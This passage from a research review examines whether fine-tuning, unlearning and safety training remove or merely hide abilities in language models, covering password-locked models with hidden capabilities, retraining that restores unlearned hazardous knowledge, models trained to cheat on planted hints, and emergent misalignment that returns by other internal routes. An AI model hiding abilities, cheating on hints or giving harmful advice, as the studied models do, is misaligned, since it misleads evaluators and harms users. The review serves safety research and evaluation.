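The first model recovered faster than the control learned, but the percentages are rough. Nearly all such figures in the paper are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged as few as 16 stories for each. With so few stories, a difference between 56% and 31% could be chance. The training loss is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 updates of retraining, the fine-tuned models got much better at predicting stories with twists, and the controls never reached the same level. Probes could also still detect twists in the fine-tuned models' activations.

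### Toxic components that training leaves in place

The wrapper experiments used supervised training on artificial tasks. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined preference training on ordinary English. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an old 24-layer base model from OpenAI, less toxic.

They first worked out how the base model produces toxic text. In each layer, a block of 4,096 neurons reads the activation vector x and adds to it

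Σ_i σ(x · k_i) v_i

Each neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The function σ makes the neuron fire strongly if x points in a similar direction to k_i, and hardly at all otherwise. When the neuron fires, it adds v_i to the activations, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors raised the scores of swear words or insults such as "idiots" and "losers".

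The researchers then ran DPO on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the value vectors for insults and every other part of the network were practically unchanged. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction.

After fine-tuning, the toxic neurons fired less often because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from these neurons' key vectors. Most of the changes were in neurons that were nearly inactive on the test prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative output, so each one added a little to the offset in the direction opposite to its own change.

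If this account is right, making the toxic neurons easier to trigger should undo the training. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before DPO. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. DPO had bypassed the components that produce insults without disabling them.

The result concerns one behaviour in a small model. The experiment's design also made a clear result more likely, because the researchers generated the toxic training examples by steering the model with the same probe they used to find the toxic neurons. DPO did more damage than this in Arora and colleagues' experiments with small transformers.

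The offset was spread over the whole network, whereas Jain and colleagues found wrappers in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it discourages large changes anywhere and ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Deleting a few neurons can restore a behaviour hidden by a local wrapper, but an offset spread over thousands of neurons has no single part to delete, so Lee and colleagues had to strengthen the components it bypassed.

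### Features that survive fine-tuning

These experiments each followed a single ability, but a sparse autoencoder allows a broader comparison. This second network rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. If fine-tuning had substantially changed these features, a dictionary learned from the base model should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations poorly.

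A dictionary made for a base model usually fits the chat model well, according to the studies that Marks and colleagues cite. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a typical result for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them raised the loss in predicting web text by 0.863 in the base model, for which the dictionary was made, and by 0.886 in the chat model. The two increases are close, but both are large, so the dictionary captures either model only roughly. Web text is also where a chat model should differ least from its base.

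Some of these features still control behaviour after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe work by Templeton and colleagues on features for sarcasm, secrecy and flattery, which are active on text by people who show those traits. Adding one of these features to the model's activations makes the assistant show that trait.

Fine-tuning does add some features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the same pair of Gemma models in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of concepts for two models and gives each concept a direction in each model. If a concept's direction in the base model has length zero, the concept appears to be new in the chat model. The usual training method produced 3,176 such concepts, but many were also in the base model. Either a penalty in the crosscoder's training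 objective had shrunk their base directions to zero, or the crosscoder had represented the same information in the base model with other features.

A different training objective largely avoided these errors and found more features that really were specific to the chat model. These features included ones for false information, for personal questions to the assistant, and for several kinds of request that call for a refusal. Minder and colleagues write that conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities "remains elusive".

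Other tools have the opposite problem and miss what fine-tuning added. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow, known behaviour. Its own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the model before and after fine-tuning, found a feature that controlled the behaviour in all ten. An earlier method succeeded on six, and the type of crosscoder that Minder and colleagues recommend succeeded on four or five, depending on its settings. Features that both versions of a model share may be the easiest to find because they are active on far more text than a feature for one narrow behaviour.

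Any one sparse autoencoder also misses some of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common across runs. So a researcher who finds that a hundred features survived fine-tuning can't infer that it destroyed no others. A surviving feature for sarcasm shows that the model can still represent sarcasm, but not that it can still write a sarcastic page.

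### A thousand examples, or only a prompt

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis argued that most of what an assistant can do must already have been in the base model, because so little input is needed to turn one into the other. LIMA did this in 2023 with 1,000 training examples. Lin and colleagues did it in 2024 without changing any weights, using a prompt that explained the task and gave a few examples.

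Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that performance keeps improving beyond a thousand examples. On tasks such as mathematics, they found that a model learns the right style and format within about 100 examples, but its accuracy keeps rising with more data, mainly because its reasoning improves. Accuracy grows roughly as a fixed power of the number of examples. With an invented exponent of 0.1, ten times as many examples would raise a score of 40% to about 50%. They also found that fine-tuning can help a model use facts from after its pretraining data ends.

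Both sides have good evidence, but their experiments measure different things. LIMA showed that a little fine-tuning data improves a model a lot, and Raghavendra and colleagues showed that more data improves it further. Neither result measures how much of the final ability came from the base model.

### Adaptation measured in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the two results on one scale by making the target score part of the definition. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The task's complexity given the model is

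C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

Without the model, the complexity is C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score. The difference between this and the complexity with the model is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one. Reaching a score of 70% on a task may take very few bits and reaching 90% a great many, so the findings of LIMA and of Raghavendra and colleagues no longer conflict.

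No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers measured the shortest ones they could build from prompts, training examples or small sets of extra weights. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. Text to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the more probable an example is under the model, the less it adds to the program's length. The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries.

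On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation from English to French, a program of about 4,000 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on the standard 100-point scale.

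Reaching a base model's best score could take far more.

| Base model and task | Best score | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B, maths problems | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3 7B, following precise instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B, maths problems | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

Adding more than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference for the post-trained versions of these models, which scored higher. SmolLM3, for example, reached 82.8% on the maths problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible, and that after post-training very short programs are enough to reach them.

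The researchers stress that all the lengths are upper limits, and the figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably a very loose one. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take about 6 gigabytes to store at 16 bits each, so this program is apparently a complete new copy of the model. The researchers put the training data for this task at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 4 megabytes. In principle, a program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

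The contrast with post-trained models is also harder to interpret because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, developers had included training data for both the maths problems and the instruction test in the post-training of these models. The post-trained weights therefore already contained some of the information that a base model needs from the program.

### Abilities locked behind a password

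When retraining restores a behaviour, or knowledge that developers tried to remove by unlearning, it is often unclear whether the model still had it or learned it again. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models with a hidden ability that they could check at any time.

They fine-tuned each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Most of the locked models had 7 billion parameters, and the weak model for most tasks had 1 billion. The tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to unlock each model by training it further without the password, and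 compared its new score without the password to its score with it.

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because each answer is a single letter and provides little information. One worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had.

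Unlocking also spread to subjects outside the demonstrations. Training on one area of maths unlocked the others completely, and training on code improved the locked model's performance in maths. Demonstrations for one subject could unlock another even when the two had different passwords.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often fell far short of their scores with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. An evaluator with only poor demonstrations can therefore badly underestimate a hidden ability.

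The researchers tried rewarding correct answers without any demonstrations. This recovered most of the ability in coding, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. The locked model then almost never sampled a correct solution, so there was almost nothing to reinforce, as happens with ordinary models on very hard problems.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether locking by fine-tuning is unusually easy to reverse by comparing it with locking from the start of training. They used small transformers that learned to apply chains of simple functions to four digits. Both kinds of model could be unlocked, but those locked from the start took two to four times as many examples as those locked by fine-tuning. Models with more fine-tuning on the locked behaviour were also harder to unlock.

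The locking process kept training these models in the hidden ability, because half of the examples contained the password and a good answer. Training an assistant to be polite usually includes no examples of sneering. The experiments therefore show that a little training can reveal an ability that is still present, but they don't show that abilities survive ordinary fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues add that natural abilities may be hidden in more complicated ways than behind one password, and that they did not try to make their models resist retraining.

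### Whether a retrained model is still the same model

One could object that retraining changes the weights and so produces a different model, whose behaviour is no evidence about the original. The objection is correct about what the original will do in use. If a model sneers only after retraining, people who can't retrain it won't encounter the sneering.

The objection is weaker as a point about what the original weights contain. Whatever the new model can do must come from those weights or from the program that changed them, and a short program can supply only a little information. Lee and colleagues brought back GPT-2's insults by strengthening seven neurons out of 98,304 of this kind. Listing those seven takes about 116 bits, as much as 14 or 15 characters of plain text. The vocabulary of insults and the knowledge of when to use them can't have come from that list, so they must have been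 in the original weights.

As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to an Olmo3 7B network with random weights. None of the programs got it above 1.1% on the maths problems, compared with a best score of 67.6% with the pretrained weights. The programs themselves therefore contained almost none of the ability.

Program length also shows that a large shift in probability can amount to little information. Suppose a developer retrains an assistant on sneering replies. If the assistant sneered once in 88,000 conversations before retraining, the first training example takes about 16 bits more to specify than it would if the assistant had always sneered, because log₂ 88,000 is about 16. At one sneer in 2 × 10²² conversations, the difference is still only 74 bits. Retraining would need to add very little information to bring the sneering back, even though no user would ever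 see that assistant sneer by default.

A short program may still be hard to find, because its length doesn't include the work of finding it. Lee and colleagues chose their seven neurons using a probe trained on more than half a million labelled comments. Similarly, a password is only a few characters long, but someone who doesn't know it may never guess it. Program length measures what someone had to add, while the number of examples or attempts is a better guide to how hard the behaviour is to recover in practice.

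The argument also requires the behaviour to be complex. A program of a few hundred bits can make a model end every reply with "sausage", but this shows only that the habit is simple to describe. The formal measure accounts for this by subtracting the program's length from C(T_δ), the length of the program needed without any model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't calculate the difference because nobody knows how to estimate C(T_δ) well for a task like mathematics.

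One could measure what fine-tuning has destroyed by comparing the length of the programs that a base model and its fine-tuned version need to produce the same behaviour. Suppose the base model needed a 2,000-bit program to write insults well in eighteenth-century naval slang. If the fine-tuned model needed 2,100 bits, fine-tuning would have only hidden the slang. If it needed 60,000, most of the vocabulary would probably be gone, and the program would have to supply it. The same comparison could measure the amount of recognition that fine-tuning added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the comparison only for useful tasks such as maths and translation, which developers have no reason to suppress.

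## Forgetting and deliberate removal of knowledge and behaviour

A simpler way to look for losses is to ask a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and count those it answers correctly before but not after. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted question by question because an average score can hide losses. For example, a model that forgets one American president and learns another scores the same as before.

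### Counting forgotten answers

Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some apparent forgetting is only luck. A model that guesses right before training and wrong afterwards hasn't forgotten anything. A model that guesses at random both times will show this pattern on 25% of yes-or-no questions.

To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There are then k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy a gets a fraction (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. The share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

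(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and they subtract this from the share that actually did. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, while 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 10% × 30%, or 3%, so the model has forgotten the answers to 9% of the questions. It really knew 60% of the answers before training, so it has lost 15% of what it knew, although its average score hasn't changed.

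The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, after the correction.

| Training | Model | Known before | Forgotten | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 72.3% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
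| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant on a small dataset | LIMO v1 32B | 74.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Heavy training on maths | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost about a fifth of its original right answers but gained slightly more new ones than it lost, so the total barely changed. Many earlier studies of fine-tuning reported more forgetting. OpenMath2, however, lost more than half of its original right answers.

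How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the range of its training data than on the training method. Among models trained to reason, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning led to similar amounts of forgetting, while models trained only on maths or code forgot more than models trained on a mixture. Larger models usually forgot less.

Losses also differed by subject. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B no longer correctly answered 5.9% of the questions in science and technology, compared with 25.3% in the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture. That category contains only two tests, on sport and film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of culture in general. The biggest gains were in maths problems that require a written answer. QwQ 32B newly solved 54.8% of them.

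### Why a wrong answer does not prove a loss

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct 7B seemed to have forgotten the answers to 21.4% of the questions, but mainly because it often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Some models trained on code reasoning gave a number when told to give the letter of an option. When the experimenters used another language model to identify the intended answers, the most extreme results became milder, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

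The prompts also differed. Base models received worked examples, while fine-tuned models received instructions without examples, so some of the changes, including the gains, may come from the prompts. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over base models to better instruction following.

Random sampling is another possible source of error. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly both before and after training, it will be right the first time and wrong the second time in 24% of comparisons. The correction for guessing removes only part of this apparent forgetting. But the effect seems small in practice, at least for large models. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that apparently changed little in training, had a forgetting rate of only 1.3%. For the other models, counting only answers that agreed across repeated runs also gave similar results.

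Most of the measured changes are therefore probably real changes in what the models answer, but the experiment doesn't show how many lost answers would return with a better prompt or a little retraining.

The researchers tried to recover lost abilities by mixing a model's weights with its weights from before training. This works poorly when training has changed the weights a lot. Further pretraining on code changed the weights of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B by 87% of their original size, and mixing them with the base model's weights lost abilities from both models. The training that produced OpenThinker 7B changed the weights by only 1.8%, and mixing gave a slight overall improvement.

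### Attempts to remove knowledge

Developers sometimes want a model to forget private information it has learned, or facts that would help someone make a weapon. Unlearning aims to remove chosen information while keeping everything else. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen unlearning methods, some of which change the weights while others intervene only when the model is running, for example by editing its activations. Methods of the second kind can hide information but leave it in the weights.

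The simplest way to change the weights is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make text about the unwanted subject less probable. Developers usually combine it with normal training on other text to protect the model's other abilities. Another method trains the model to say it doesn't know. A third, called RMU, disturbs the model's activations when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

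After any of these, a model that no longer gives a fact may have lost it or may only have stopped saying it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this date, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then gone through the same unlearning. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero:

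I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a version of the retraining test. They made a model unlearn facts that were unrelated to each other, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on some of them and asked about the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the model also recovers the years it was not retrained on, that information must still have been in its weights.

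The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, gradient ascent with protective training, and training on wrong answers, all of which lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts. Retraining then restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining that the retraining had not covered. This figure includes lucky guesses, since a model that knew nothing would score 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60%, 88% of that accuracy would be 53%. Measured from 25%, the recovery would be 79%, which is still most of the information.

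Deeb and Roger's main results are for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. They also tested stronger unlearning, which damages the model's other abilities more. Their results suggest that unlearning works better on facts a model learned recently through fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

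### Models that never saw the material

The retraining test needs a control model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, provide one by removing documents about biological threats before pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged 8% to 10% of the documents. In the strictest version, they discarded all of these. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. To avoid working with dangerous facts, they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

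The filtered models did poorly on these questions, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the material, which used up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the subject. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much training. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers have consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

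A model that really lacks the knowledge is therefore slow to acquire it, while models that have gone through unlearning or similar treatment regain it quickly, which is good evidence that they had kept most of it. The comparison may exaggerate how much they kept, because the filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little, and a filtered model may lack some ordinary biology that would help it learn the rest.

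The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a document and reason from it. Filtering would probably work less well on a behaviour such as sneering, because a few examples in a prompt can convey most of what a model needs to sneer, but not years of laboratory findings.

### Suppressing a behaviour after it appears

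Developers who find that a model misbehaves usually can't afford to pretrain it again, so they train it further to stop the misbehaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how long such a fix lasts. They trained models to misbehave, tried several ways to suppress the misbehaviour, and then continued training to see whether it returned.

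One kind of misbehaviour depended on a cue, which was a hint towards a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed option E. The experimenters trained models to follow these hints, then measured how often a hint made a model switch to the wrong answer on questions it got right without one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B switched 26.1% of the time before this training and 70.3% afterwards.

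To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 questions with hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on honest reasoning and the right answer, while the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO rewarded right answers and penalised planted ones. The researchers also proposed a method called PEARL, based on a finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model may therefore avoid starting a bad reply but still finish one already begun. PEARL takes bad replies saved earlier, cuts them off at random points, and rewards the model for recovering from there.

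The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint after suppression and after two kinds of further training. The harmless training used 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to hints.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After harmless training | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

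Harmless training roughly doubled the rate of cheating for all three methods. But GPT-OSS-20B already followed hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so it may have been returning to its original behaviour rather than recovering what that training taught it.

The cheating also did not return especially fast when the experimenters trained for it again. After supervised suppression, training on 2,000 examples produced about half the 70.3% cheating rate that the same number had produced in the original training. In some experiments with synthetic tasks, retraining has revived hidden abilities much faster than this. Suppression seems to have left the model harder to train to cheat than it was at the start, although the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways.

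A low rate of cheating can also be misleading. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.6% in the smaller Qwen3-4B, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints. It still got 39.5% of the questions without hints right, so gradient ascent had mainly ruined its answers to questions with hints. On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent left the cheating rate at 44.7%.

The other kind of misbehaviour had no particular trigger. The experimenters trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. It once suggested expired medicines to a user who complained of boredom. Without a trigger to target, they had to use general safety examples to suppress the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.8%. GRPO and PEARL, each after a short round of supervised training, cut it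 to 3.2% and 1.0% respectively.

Harmless training hardly changed these rates. Later training may tend to move a model back towards its original behaviour, and the original GPT-OSS-20B presumably gave very few harmful answers to such questions. That would explain the result, but He and colleagues don't test it. The misalignment returned only when they trained the model on insecure code again. After 18,000 examples, the rate was 14.8% for the model with supervised suppression, 6.3% for the one with GRPO, and still under 2% for the one with PEARL.

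PEARL was not always the most durable method. Supervised fine-tuning held up better when the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 new examples of cheating, probably because it had trained the model directly on the cue that triggered the behaviour.

### Misbehaviour that finds another route

Developers could also try to stop a bad behaviour from forming. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give bad financial advice, which made it misaligned on 40% of unrelated test prompts, up from 0%. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found 20 features in the model's twentieth layer that controlled the effect. Pushing these features one way made the original model misbehave, and pushing them the other way made the misaligned model behave better.

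They then repeated the training with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. With a strong penalty, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the replies were incoherent. When they also froze the layers after the twentieth, misalignment was about 3% and the replies stayed nearly as coherent as before. The models still learned to give bad financial advice, as the training data required. The same 20 features also worked for other subjects, including bad legal and medical advice.

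These results came after one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, so changes in those layers alone couldn't explain it. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the fine-tuned model's twentieth-layer activations with the original model's as it generated replies. The cause was therefore already present at that layer, in a form the penalty did not cover. A second search found new features there that could control the behaviour, and penalising these along with the original set kept misalignment lower.

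This experiment shows that a network can produce the same behaviour through different internal features, so a developer who finds the known features inactive can't conclude that the model has become unable to misbehave. The experiment doesn't show that harmless training revives blocked behaviour, because all the training data was bad advice.

### Good behaviour can wear off too

Later training can also erase behaviour that developers want. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to see the world through a philosophy of impermanence. This training was meant to make the model less likely to harm others in its own interest. The test used fictional scenarios involving murder or exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data out of a system).

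One version had learned the philosophy only by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by Claude. Another had first been trained on synthetic documents in an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both further on harmless general instructions, with answers in Qwen3-32B's own style of reasoning. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model in the test scenarios, compared with 39% for the version with midtraining. Both versions also got better at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which the earlier training had made them worse.

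The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Their choice of harmless data probably also made the loss larger. Qwen3-32B had written the answers, so training on them taught the models to respond more like the original. Data from another source might have eroded the behaviour less. The model kept both the wanted behaviour and most of its ability on the science questions when they mixed similar data into the training that taught the philosophy, but when they added it afterwards, the ability recovered and the behaviour wore off.

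Training on unrelated data can remove bad behaviour in the same way. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, GRPO failed completely on Qwen3-4B, leaving the model following planted hints 74.8% of the time. After training on the harmless reasoning examples, the model followed them only 5.2% of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints doubled. The training objective doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, so a disposition recently added by fine-tuning can wear off whether or not the developer wants to keep it.

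How a model acquires a disposition seems to affect how long it lasts. Midtraining made the wanted behaviour more durable, and hidden abilities in password-locked models were harder to unlock when the locking had been part of training from the start. Practice at recovering from bad beginnings, as in PEARL, also helped, even though it came late in training. A disposition that has worn off may still be recoverable, though. De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often the models misbehaved in a fixed set of scenarios, which doesn't rule out that a system prompt or a short round of retraining could restore the better behaviour.

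A company that fine-tunes a polite, cautious assistant on its own documents should therefore retest the assistant's behaviour. Good scores on ability tests would not reveal a loss of politeness or caution, since in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment those scores rose while the wanted behaviour was disappearing.
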